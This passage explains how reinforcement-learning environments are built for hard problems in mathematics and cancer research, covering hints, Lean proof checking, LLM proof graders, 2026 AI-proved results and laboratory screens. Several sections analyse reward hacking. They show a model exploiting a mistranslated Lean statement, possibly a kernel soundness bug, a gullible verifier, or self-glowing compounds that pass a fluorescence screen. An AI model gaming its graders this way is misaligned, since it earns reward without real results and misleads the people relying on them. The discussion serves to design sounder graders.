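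With GRPO, the method improved results for two small models on all five types of puzzle, by 1.3 to 22.3 points. The largest gain was on a word-sorting task, where success rose from 53.3% to 75.7%. A harder test used Q, a terse programming language for financial databases that appears in little public code. The untrained model solved none of the test problems, and only 0.4% when it had examples to read. Ordinary training raised its success rate to 5.0%, and training with disappearing examples raised it to 26.3%. Ordinary training had mostly taught the model to write valid Q, since 89% of its programs were valid but few solved the problem.

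The examples can also hurt performance. When Agashe and colleagues switched to another training algorithm, results improved a lot on three puzzles but got worse on two, and success at manipulating grids of numbers fell from 8.7% to 1.7%. On a pattern-finding puzzle, the success rate was 23% when training started with examples in every prompt, 31% when it started with them in half the prompts, and 26% with no examples.

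### Splitting a problem into parts

A model may have all the knowledge a problem requires and still fail to combine it into a solution. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a model to break problems up and another to solve them.

1. The first copy, the decomposer, reads a problem and writes sub-questions. Another model then tries the original problem several times with the sub-questions in front of it. The decomposer earns a reward of 1 if its output has the right format and at least one of these tries is correct, and 0 otherwise.
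2. The trained decomposer writes sub-questions for every problem in the training set.
3. The second copy, the reasoner, makes 32 attempts at each problem without help. If its average score falls below a threshold, it tries again with the sub-questions.
4. The software keeps some of the correct solutions from the assisted tries and trains the reasoner to produce them from the problem alone.

The sub-questions are short and vague. One problem is to find how many students are in both a mathematics club and a science club, given the numbers in each club and in neither. The decomposer suggests only that the reasoner use set theory and write equations relating the groups. When the researchers dropped the format requirement and rewarded the decomposer for success on a single try, it started writing out the whole solution.

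A model with 7 billion weights averaged 20.9% on eight mathematics tests before training, 23.4% after GRPO and 26.5% with the sub-questions. Doubling the number of attempts in ordinary training to 64 gave 23.2%, so extra attempts don't explain the gain from the sub-questions. The other three models gained less, about one point over GRPO. On the hardest test, the first model's score fell from 2.9% with GRPO to 1.8% with the sub-questions, but it solved so few problems in either case that the difference may be chance.

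### Credit for each step of an analysis

Failed attempts usually contain more information than the fact that they failed. Patel observes in *bits per sample* that an entrepreneur learns a lot from running a startup, but very little of it from whether the startup succeeded. Partial credit uses some of this information, but a crude version soon stops working. When *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed, learning stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. The partial score was more useful as a warm-up, before training switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test.

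*Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SciDisco, a more elaborate version for data analysis. The system has a language model use templates to propose hypotheses about open scientific datasets. It runs a reference analysis of each hypothesis and keeps those for which the analysis works. It then stores a hidden graph of the steps a sound analysis must include, the evidence each step must produce, and which steps must come before others. This produced 1,686 environments, including 334 in medicine and 325 in biology.

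In one task, the model has to determine whether the number of flu-like illnesses in a particular age group helps to predict the total in a later week. The model sees the question and the weekly data. A hidden graph lists ten analysis steps, which include loading the data, fitting a model that uses the earlier week's figures, testing whether the remaining errors look random, and checking whether another method leads to the same conclusion. Submitting the conclusion is the eleventh step. Each accepted step earns 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of analysis steps, so each earns 1/11 here. The grader rejects a turn that repeats finished work, skips ahead or combines several steps.

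The training algorithm compares eight attempts turn by turn. Suppose two of them complete a step on their fourth turn, which earns a reward of 1/11, and the other six do not. The average reward for that turn is 2/8 × 1/11, or about 0.023. What the model wrote on that turn gets an advantage of about +0.068 in the two attempts that made progress and −0.023 in the others. The model can learn from this turn even if all eight attempts reach the wrong conclusion.

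Xu and colleagues first trained a model with 14 billion weights to imitate 5,620 successful analyses, which raised its success rate on DataSciBench, a test of data-science work, from 32.4% to 46.8%. Adding reinforcement learning with GRPO raised it to 49.5%, and adding step-by-step credit instead raised it to 56.3%. The trained model also scored highest among the models they compared on DiscoveryBench, which tests whether a model can find hypotheses in scientific data. On a test using business data, it solved only 17.8% of the tasks, while a smaller specialized model solved 38.9%.

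Ten scientists reviewed the rules for accepting steps and their order, but they did not check the grader's decisions on actual attempts. The rules reward a particular way of working, so a good analyst who ran three checks in one program would get no credit for that turn. The researchers acknowledge that an accepted step is only a proxy for scientific quality and does not show that the model has discovered anything new.

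### Which remedies need a known solution

Several other methods make hard problems usable for training by giving away part of the answer. Qu and colleagues eventually succeeded by showing the model the opening of a human-written solution, using the shortest opening that led to at least one success. After training on equal numbers of problems with and without this help, the model could solve more of the hard problems unaided. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) has the model write its own hints, but lets it see the correct answer while doing so. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) takes problems that a model failed 64 times and rewrites them in easier formats. *LatentRevise* (2026) revises the model's failed attempts into successful ones, which improved results on mathematics benchmarks.

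The methods differ in how much somebody has to know before training begins.

| Method | What it needs | Could it work on an open conjecture? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of a solution (Qu and colleagues) | A written solution | No |
| Hints based on the answer (*Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*) | The correct answer | No |
| Easier formats (*Cog-DRIFT*) | The correct answer | No |
| Credit for steps (Xu and colleagues) | A reference analysis that has already run | No |
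| Sub-questions (Chen and colleagues) | A grader, and sub-questions that sometimes lead to success | Possibly, with a proof assistant as the grader |
| Disappearing examples (Agashe and colleagues) | A grader and solved problems of the same kind | Yes, if the examples are close enough |
| Easier versions (Prakash and Buvanesh) | A grader and easier problems that use the same skills | Yes, if somebody can find them |

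A rough calculation shows why a known solution is so useful. Raising a pass rate from one in a million to 2% multiplies it by 20,000, which is a little more than 2¹⁴. If success depends on a series of yes-or-no choices, a hint that settles about 14 of them would be enough, and someone who has the solution could probably write that hint in a sentence or two. Without the solution, one would have to try thousands of hints to find the right one, which would take about as many attempts at the problem as working without a hint. Gowers's measure of a proof's difficulty is based on the same reasoning.

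A model might guess useful hints more often than chance, though. Chen and colleagues tested their decomposer on four sets of problems. With sub-questions from the trained decomposer, another model solved 38.2% of the problems at least once in a fixed number of tries, compared with 34.2% when the decomposer was untrained. The gain is small and was measured on competition and textbook problems, but the decomposer had to write its hints without seeing the answers, as it would for an open problem.

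A drug hypothesis is a less promising basis for an environment. A model could study worked examples from earlier drug projects and divide the hypothesis into smaller questions, but each attempt would still need a score, and for many of those questions scoring would require an experiment. In mathematics a grader is available, and the hard part is choosing the examples or easier versions. These help if methods that worked on similar problems also work on the open one, as they largely did for the unit distance conjecture. If the open problem needs an idea that nobody has had, there may be no solved problem the model could learn it from.

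## Open mathematics: checking answers that nobody knows

Mathematics is the research field best suited to reinforcement learning, because a grader can check a proof without a reference answer. Proof assistants check formal proofs, other programs score mathematical objects, and language models can grade proofs written in ordinary prose.

### Formal proofs and faithful statements

In the proof assistant Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. Freer and Subramanian (*Lean*, 2026) see this as a natural fit for AI, because the proof can come from an untrustworthy source as long as the kernel is sound.

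Somebody still has to translate the question into Lean, and a wrong translation can pass unnoticed. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem holds that two positive whole numbers raised to the nth power never add up to another nth power if n is at least 3. A first attempt to state it in Lean might look like this:

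```
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (h : n ≥ 3) : a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The brackets introduce four natural numbers and the condition on n, and the claim comes after the last colon. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Two more conditions repair it:

```
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : a > 0) (hb : b > 0) (h : n ≥ 3) :
    a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
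```

Suppose Fermat's question were still open, and a company rewarded a model for either proving or disproving the first version. The model could earn the full reward by setting variables to zero. Lean would have checked the proof correctly, but the reward would be for a result that has no bearing on Fermat's question.

Loopholes like this do more damage when the real questions are harder. Suppose 50 of 1,000 formal statements have one. If the model finds all 50 but solves only 10 of the other 950, then 50 of its 60 rewards come from bad translations. A mistranslated statement can still be good practice, since it is a definite claim to prove or disprove. It becomes a problem when it is trivially easy, or when people want the answer to the original question.

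A Lean expert would spot the missing conditions in Fermat's theorem at once, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. According to Xena, one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check carefully. The company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions, and he thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If the list had left out a group, the theorem would have been false. This kind of evidence isn't available for an open conjecture, because nobody knows whether it has a proof.

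Long formal proofs also take a lot of computing to check. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model formalized the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory trying to compile it, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Running a check of that size on every attempt in a training run would be impractical.

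The kernel can also have bugs. Lean has had at least one soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept a false proof, and reinforcement learning might teach a model to exploit the next one. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community guarded against all these dangers when checking it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks, which took about a day.

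1. The formal statement was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same raw proof file.
3. Two separate tools compared the theorem that the code proves with the statement in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. Several independent checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the raw proof. Two of these come with formal proofs of their own that they cannot accept a false one.

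A company could automate the last three checks for every task in an environment. The first check took experts years, and nobody has done it for most open problems.

### Programs that score a construction

Some open problems can be solved by finding an object that an ordinary program can test directly. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. For decades nobody knew whether one with 668 rows existed. There are more than 10^134,000 ways to fill such a grid, far too many to search, but a computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows in a moment. In August 2026 an Anthropic researcher reported a solution by three people and Claude, and Epoch AI provisionally credited it to AI.

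The problem came from FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark in which every unsolved problem has its own checking program. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that mathematicians propose the problems and that paying them is the main cost, because the programs take a lot of work to write. Epoch AI tests each program on already solved variants of the problem.

Even so, Epoch AI has had to drop several problems. It dropped two because it decided that the checking program would not recognize correct solutions reliably enough, and another because it was no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough to check. It also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that its programs could accept. In the version with 50 problems, that would be 5 to 20 tasks on which even a perfect model would never score.

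This type of grader also excludes much of mathematics. A program can confirm that an object has the right properties, but it usually cannot confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI says the benchmark therefore omits very many important questions. It leans towards combinatorics and number theory.

Questions about records are better suited to training, because the score can rise gradually. Mathematicians used AlphaEvolve, Google's guess-and-check system, to look for better constructions for 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports. AlphaEvolve searches without changing the weights of its language model, so the scores don't train the model.

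### Models that grade written proofs

Mathematicians write nearly all their proofs in prose and symbols that neither Lean nor a scoring program can check. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students, an experimental OpenAI model wrote proofs of this kind without tools or internet access. Three former medallists gave the proofs 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Sheryl Hsu, one of the model's developers, told Scientific American that the ability to grade outputs that aren't single answers contributed a lot to the success (*Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, 2025). OpenAI has not explained how it graded such outputs.

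DeepSeek gave more detail about DeepSeekMath-V2, a model it released in November 2025.

1. Experts scored a collection of written proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a serious error.
2. A model, the verifier, learned to list the faults in a proof and predict the experts' score.
3. Since a verifier could predict the right score while inventing faults, another model checked whether the faults were real, and this became part of the verifier's reward.
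4. A proof-writing model then trained with the verifier's score as its reward. It also had to assess its own proofs, and earned more if its assessment matched the verifier's.

DeepSeekMath-V2 reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a hard competition for American undergraduates. But a verifier is a language model too, and a proof-writing model could learn to produce convincing but wrong proofs that the verifier accepts, as happened with rubrics. The risk is greater on open problems, where experts might take weeks to find a subtle error in a proof.

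Formalization can catch such errors. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can now have it verify a paper in Lean. But Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, estimates from sparse public data that AI companies spent an average of about $110 on computing to solve an open problem and $940 to formalize a solution. At that rate, formalizing 64 attempts at one problem would cost about $60,000. A company could instead have a model grade every attempt, then formalize only a sample, mostly proofs that the model graded highly.

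### Building an environment around one problem

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof gets round the lack of successes on very hard problems by making its own easier ones. It first trained on about 80 million formal statements, which a language model had translated from ordinary problems. For an especially hard target, it then goes through these steps:

1. A language model writes a large number of variants of the target in Lean, such as special cases, generalizations and simpler statements that resemble it.
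2. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each variant, and Lean checks the results.
3. The training algorithm updates the weights after successes, and AlphaProof returns to the target and to the variants it has not yet solved.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, although some took it up to three days. The method doesn't require a known answer to the target problem or any variant, so it could work on an open conjecture. Variants also tend to use the same methods as the target, and in the experiments with networks and competition problems, sharing methods seemed to determine whether easier problems helped. But a conjecture's variants may all be either easy or as hard as the conjecture itself.

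Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trained a model on a single open problem without any variants. They chose problems with a gradual score, such as Erdős's minimum overlap problem. In this problem, one splits the numbers from 1 to 2n into two groups of equal size, A and B, and counts, for each whole number k, the pairs (a from A, b from B) for which a − b = k. The aim is to make the largest count as small as possible. As n grows, the smallest achievable maximum divided by n approaches a constant. Before AI systems worked on the problem, mathematicians knew only that this constant was between 0.379005 and 0.380927.

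Each round of the training had four steps.

1. The software picked eight starting points from a store of earlier solutions. It favoured those that had scored well or led to good results, and gave a bonus to those it had seldom tried.
2. The model made 64 attempts from each starting point. Each attempt was a program to build a new construction or improve the old one.
3. The grader ran each program for up to 10 minutes and calculated the bound that its construction established. Invalid constructions scored zero.
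4. The new constructions went into the store, and the algorithm updated the weights.

After 50 rounds, or 25,600 attempts, the researchers kept the best construction. A run cost about $500.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but a new record requires only one excellent attempt. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore replaced GRPO's advantage with one that grows exponentially with the score:

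A_i = e^(β r_i) / mean(e^(β r)) − 1

A larger β puts more emphasis on the best attempt, and the software adjusts β during the run. Another term keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose four attempts score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and β is 2.

| Score | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage with exponential weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.34 | −0.99 |
| 2 | −0.45 | −0.94 |
| 3 | +0.45 | −0.53 |
| 4 | +1.34 | +2.46 |

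GRPO would also reinforce the second-best attempt, while the exponential weights reinforce only the best one.

To measure how much the training added, the researchers had the same model make 25,600 attempts with its weights unchanged and no store of earlier solutions. The table also includes two inequalities about functions.

| Problem | Best by people | Best by earlier AI | 25,600 attempts, no training | With training |
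|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |

Training produced new records on two of the three problems. Repeated attempts alone also beat the old record on the minimum overlap problem, but they did not match the best human result on the first inequality. The comparison does not separate the effect of changing the weights from that of reusing earlier solutions. Even so, the records are direct public evidence that an environment for one unsolved problem can produce a new result.

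The new results are small. The overlap record closed about 2.5% of the remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds, and better constructions alone cannot close the gap, because raising the lower bound takes a proof. The method also depends on scores that vary from one attempt to the next, so it would not work on a conjecture where attempts can only pass or fail. The researchers did not try to produce a model better at mathematics in general.

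### What AI proved in 2026

Larger results came from AI companies' own models. Binder ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in the titles and abstracts of papers. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025. Binder also checked whether AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, slightly less than their share of human results over the past decade.

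Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that in September OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. The proof lets an outside force act on the fluid, and Quanta Magazine explains that the prize version of the question allows this if the force is smooth. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, and Binder puts the cost at $2.7 million. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit, but OpenAI denies having seen Buckmaster's unpublished work on the problem. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI heavily to prove that the equations can break down even without an outside force. Both proofs have computer-checked versions.

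On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an internal model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and reported solutions or progress on 372, or 9.3%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counts 63% of these as full solutions, or a little under 6% of the problems posed. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

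About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the others over a sign error and repaired 14 more, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. The code also needs careful reading, because Xena found that it omits the paper's main theorem in about 38 of the 290 results with code. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a grader that checked only whether the code compiles would have given it full marks.

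Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. The 1859 hypothesis says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. An earlier attempt by Claude had failed, but it raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). A grader could have used that share as a convenient but imperfect measure of partial progress, because the share is a limit and could reach 100% even if some zeros were off the line. Alpöge guided the search for the full proof and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

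Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released Lean-checked proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This question, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that no method using a manageable number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity much like the determinant of a matrix. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it the field's most important result of the year so far.

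Success rates on fixed lists of problems are much lower than these announcements might suggest. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, selected 68 of Erdős's problems that were open in August 2026 and gave five models $300 per problem to prove or disprove them in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four solved none. Burnham, in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, reports Bloom's estimate that AI had already solved three to five problems of similar quality, which the list leaves out. The test also used public models on small budgets, whereas the October results came from an unreleased model and include partial progress.

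Results on FrontierMath: Open Problems are harder to summarize, because people and AI often share the work. At first, Epoch AI credited AI only with solutions that AI had found by itself. By September 2026, people had solved several problems by directing AI closely, and probably would not have solved them otherwise, so Epoch AI added a "human + AI" category. For one problem, about the Mathieu group M23, a member of the team thought it practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's.

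### What the proofs show about training

These results show that models can solve famous open problems. They are weaker evidence about environments, because the companies have not disclosed how they trained the models. OpenAI's October release includes summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results and figures for the computing used, but nothing about the tasks or graders used in training.

The October results still narrow the possibilities, because a single agent working for about three hours cannot search on anything like the scale of the Navier–Stokes project. Much of the ability must therefore already have been in the model's weights. It could have come from training on formal proofs, written proofs, ordinary competition problems or general reasoning tasks. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture left the same question open.

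Some of the progress may have come from trying more problems. After OpenAI's Astra model solved ten open problems in August, people gave the same problems to other models without hints. The blogger thezvi concluded in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that there had been a backlog of proofs that existing models could already find. For such problems, a company would need a list of questions and a way to check the answers, but no new training.

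A checker can also help without any training. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes an agent that solved nine open Erdős problems by proposing proof strategies and having Lean verify each step. A company could use the same Lean grader to train a model, to filter its answers or to test it afterwards. So far only OpenAI has bought access to Epoch AI's checking programs, but the purchase alone does not show which of these uses it intended.

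The new proofs make mathematics environments easier to produce. A large Lean proof consists of many smaller results, each with an exact statement and a known proof. If these results average 50 lines, Alpöge's library contains about 340,000 of them. Many would be trivial and some would be useful only inside the larger proof, but a company could turn the rest into tasks of graded difficulty by hiding their proofs. Because these problems are already solved, they would provide more practice but wouldn't show whether practice on open problems has any further benefit.

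### What no checker scores

Lean checks whether a proof is correct but doesn't measure how important the theorem is, so it would accept a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis just as it accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 4. Deciding which questions are worth answering is a large part of mathematics, and people had already done that for the 4,000 problems OpenAI posed. Epoch AI asks an editorial board to sort its problems into four levels, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". Thomas Bloom, a board member, says in Epoch AI's commentary that tastes differ widely, and he expects every mathematician to wonder why some of the problems were included.

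The first problem that AI solved on the benchmark shows how uncertain these judgments are. It was a 2019 conjecture by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had failed to prove it in several attempts. Brian thought a solution would be publishable and would probably lead to new questions, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Epoch AI later removed the problem because it no longer considered it notable enough. Binder's count of how often papers mention a problem is more objective, but as a reward it would favour already famous problems and give no credit for a good new question.

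Definitions are harder still to grade, because a definition is neither true nor false. Mathematicians value one if it makes later proofs shorter or connects subjects that had seemed unrelated, and it can take decades to see whether it does. In July 2026 Epoch AI wrote that even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques, and that developing new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step. The October results made it harder to distinguish known techniques from new theory. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognized one of his own favourite techniques in two solutions to very different problems, but still called the solutions "deeply creative".

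A correct proof may also explain very little. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge's proof came with a four-page note and no paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities are fully confident that the proof is right, and look forward to work that will explain its new ideas. In the past, mathematicians usually understood a proof before they were sure it was right.

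Many mathematicians think the companies are neglecting this side of the subject. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that more than two dozen Fields medallists signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatens the purpose of mathematical research. An independent advisory group asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that researchers cannot use. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about AI but argue that rushing to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage.

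Others think the results matter more than the objections suggest. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers said that a person who had proved the October result on the Riemann hypothesis, which did not fully prove the hypothesis, would have won an instant Fields Medal. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) was impatient with a group that complained mathematicians had not asked for the work. But he also wants human understanding to stay at the centre of mathematics, and expects that people who understood the ideas in all 372 results could do many new things with them.

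A grader could perhaps measure the quality of an explanation indirectly, by giving it to a second model that had failed to prove the theorem and checking whether that model could then prove it, or prove a related theorem that the explanation does not mention. If the grader tested only the original theorem, a copy of the proof would score highest. Such a grader could run automatically and in bulk, but it would reward whatever helps a model, which might be quite different from what a person needs.

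## Cancer research: what can be checked, how fast and how reliably

No single check can establish whether a cancer drug works, in the way that a proof assistant can verify a proof in one step. Researchers instead run a series of checks, from data analysis to trials in patients, each slower and more expensive than the last. To train a model on cancer research, a company would have to decide which of these checks should supply the score.

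A recent hypothesis about the drug silmitasertib illustrates the choices. Cells use molecules called MHC-I to display fragments of their proteins on their surfaces, and the immune system's T cells kill cells whose fragments look abnormal. Many tumours escape T cells because they display too few fragments. The hypothesis is that silmitasertib makes tumour cells display more fragments, but only if the tissue already contains a little interferon, a protein that cells release as an alarm signal.

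### From data to patients

The hypothesis came from C2S-Scale, a model with 27 billion weights that Google and Yale University built to predict how cells behave. *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025) describes how the team used it. To represent a cell as text for the model, researchers measure how active each gene is and list the genes' names from most to least active. This loses very little of the information in the measurement, according to *Scaling Large Language Models for Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis* (Rizvi, Levine and colleagues, 2025).

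The team simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs both in patient samples with a low level of interferon signalling and in isolated cells with no immune activity around them. They looked for drugs that would increase the display of fragments only in the patient samples, and silmitasertib stood out. Between 10% and 30% of the model's hits already appeared in the literature, so some of the predicted effects were real. The other hits could have been discoveries or mistakes.

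The next check used living cells of a type absent from the model's training data. Silmitasertib alone had no effect, a low dose of interferon had a modest effect, and the two together increased the display by roughly 50%, according to Azizi and Perozzi. The newsletter writer Bhakthan lists smaller increases from the research paper, ranging from 13.6% to 37.3% depending on the cells, the type of interferon and the dose. An automatic grader would need a threshold for success, and at 20% the drug would pass in four of the six combinations Bhakthan lists and fail in two.

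A mouse study can then show whether a tumour shrinks in a body with a blood supply and an immune system, but a good result may not carry over to people. Drugs that activate STING, a protein that triggers the cell's interferon response, are one example. They provoke responses against tumours, but clinical trials have not supported their use in people, according to *Characterization of a transmembrane activating STING agonist using genetically humanized mice* (2026). Some of these drugs act only on the human form of the protein, so they can't be tested in ordinary mice.

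Trials in patients have three phases. The trial figures in the table come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), via AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, and cover all types of drugs. The costs are rough orders of magnitude.

| Check | Usual time | Rough cost | Chance that a drug that passes will also pass the next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Seconds to hours | Under a dollar per drug | No general figure |
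| Cells in a dish | Hours to days | Hundreds to thousands of dollars | No general figure |
| Mice | Months | Tens of thousands of dollars | About 70% |
| Phase 1: safety and dose, 20 to 100 people | Several months | Millions of dollars | About 33% |
| Phase 2: signs of benefit, up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Tens of millions of dollars | 25% to 30% |
| Phase 3: comparison with the alternative, 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars | The regulator decides |

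Multiplying the three percentages suggests that 6% to 7% of drugs get through all three phases. McKenna (2026), in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, puts the success rate of cancer drugs in trials lower, at 4.1%, and estimates that developing one takes about 14 years and $1.2 billion. Nearly every drug that enters a trial has already done well in cells and animals, so even among cancer drugs with good laboratory results, only about one in 25 succeeds in patients.

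A pass rate of 4.1% would not in itself prevent training, since it is above the 2% to 3% that Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted from a task. But the score would arrive years after the attempt, if it arrived at all. The drug-data company Larvol lists a trial of silmitasertib for medulloblastoma, a brain tumour, that closed after enrolling 21 of an intended 66 patients. It closed because the National Cancer Institute would not extend the research group's grant, which had nothing to do with whether the drug worked.

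As of October 2026, no drug discovered or designed with AI had full FDA approval, so a grader that required approval would not yet have rewarded any attempt. The closest candidate, zasocitinib, should get a decision in early 2027, though people disagree about whether AI discovered it. Training a model on cancer research today therefore requires an earlier check.

### What a noisy screen would reward

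The obvious substitute is a screen, a quick test on cells that a laboratory can repeat for thousands of candidates. Suppose that 1% of a model's hypotheses are true. The screen has a power of 80%, meaning that it detects 80% of the true ones, and it wrongly passes 5% of the false ones. The share of its positive results that are true is then

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.14

If 100 of 10,000 hypotheses were true, and the screen passed 80 of them along with 495 of the 9,900 false ones, about 86% of the rewards would go to false hypotheses.

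GRPO would reinforce every positive result in a group equally. A group of 64 hypotheses would contain, on average, about 0.5 true positives and 3.2 false positives, so most of the reinforcement would go to false hypotheses. If the screen's mistakes are random, training would still slowly improve the model, because a true hypothesis earns a reward 80% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. But running enough updates would be expensive. At $500 per test, 1,000 groups of 64 would cost $32 million.

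Repeating the test on the positives helps a great deal, provided that each test makes its mistakes independently.

| Positive results required | Tests in total | True hypotheses that pass | False hypotheses that pass | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10,000 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Two | 10,575 | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| Three | 10,664 | 51 | 1 | 98% |

Replicating results in a second and third round adds less than 7% to the number of tests, because the laboratory retests only the positives. But the extra rounds triple the wait for a final score and discard 29 of the 80 true hypotheses that passed the first round. A company could avoid some of this delay and loss by scaling the reward to the evidence, giving 0.14 for one positive result, 0.72 for two and 0.98 for three.

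Mistakes that repeat in every test are more dangerous than random ones. The silmitasertib experiment measured the display of fragments by fluorescence, counting brighter cells as a larger effect. A compound that glows by itself could therefore look like a success every time. Suppose that 100 of the 9,900 false hypotheses involve such compounds. They would earn a reward in every test, whereas a drug that works would earn one in only 80% of tests, so training would teach the model to prefer glowing compounds. This is reward hacking, even if the model never reasons about cheating. Replication would not remove the glowing compounds, because all 100 would also pass the second and third tests. The laboratory would need a different kind of test, such as checking whether T cells kill the treated cells.

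A model can also reach the right answer through poor reasoning, as in the puzzles that Yu and colleagues studied. *DC-W2S* (2026) warns that in biology, building on such reasoning may waste a lot of laboratory effort. It proposes training a separate model to score each step of the reasoning, starting from unreliable labels because experts are too expensive to check every step. Such a model could also help with the screen's false positives by giving less credit to poorly argued hypotheses. But it may give too little credit to surprising hypotheses that are true, because their arguments may look weaker.

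### Experiments that somebody has already done

Developers can use past laboratory experiments to score a model without waiting for new experiments. They hide the results, let the model choose what to test, and then look up what happened.

*Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) applies this idea to CRISPR screens, in which biologists switch off genes one at a time to find "hits", the genes that affect a cell's behaviour. Testing every gene is expensive, so the paper's system, AssayLoop, learns from past screens which genes to test first. It combines this strategy with biological knowledge from pretraining and adjusts its choices as results come in.

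The researchers tested AssayLoop on screens from a later period than its training data. After testing about 5% of the genes, it had found 27.7% of the hits, 5.67 times as many as random choice would find. At that rate, testing 1,000 genes in a screen of 20,000 genes with 500 hits would find nearly 140 hits instead of about 25. The strategy also worked for kinds of cell behaviour absent from its training data, and it improved as the researchers added more past screens. AssayLoop was trained directly on experimental results, but other people had already paid for those experiments.

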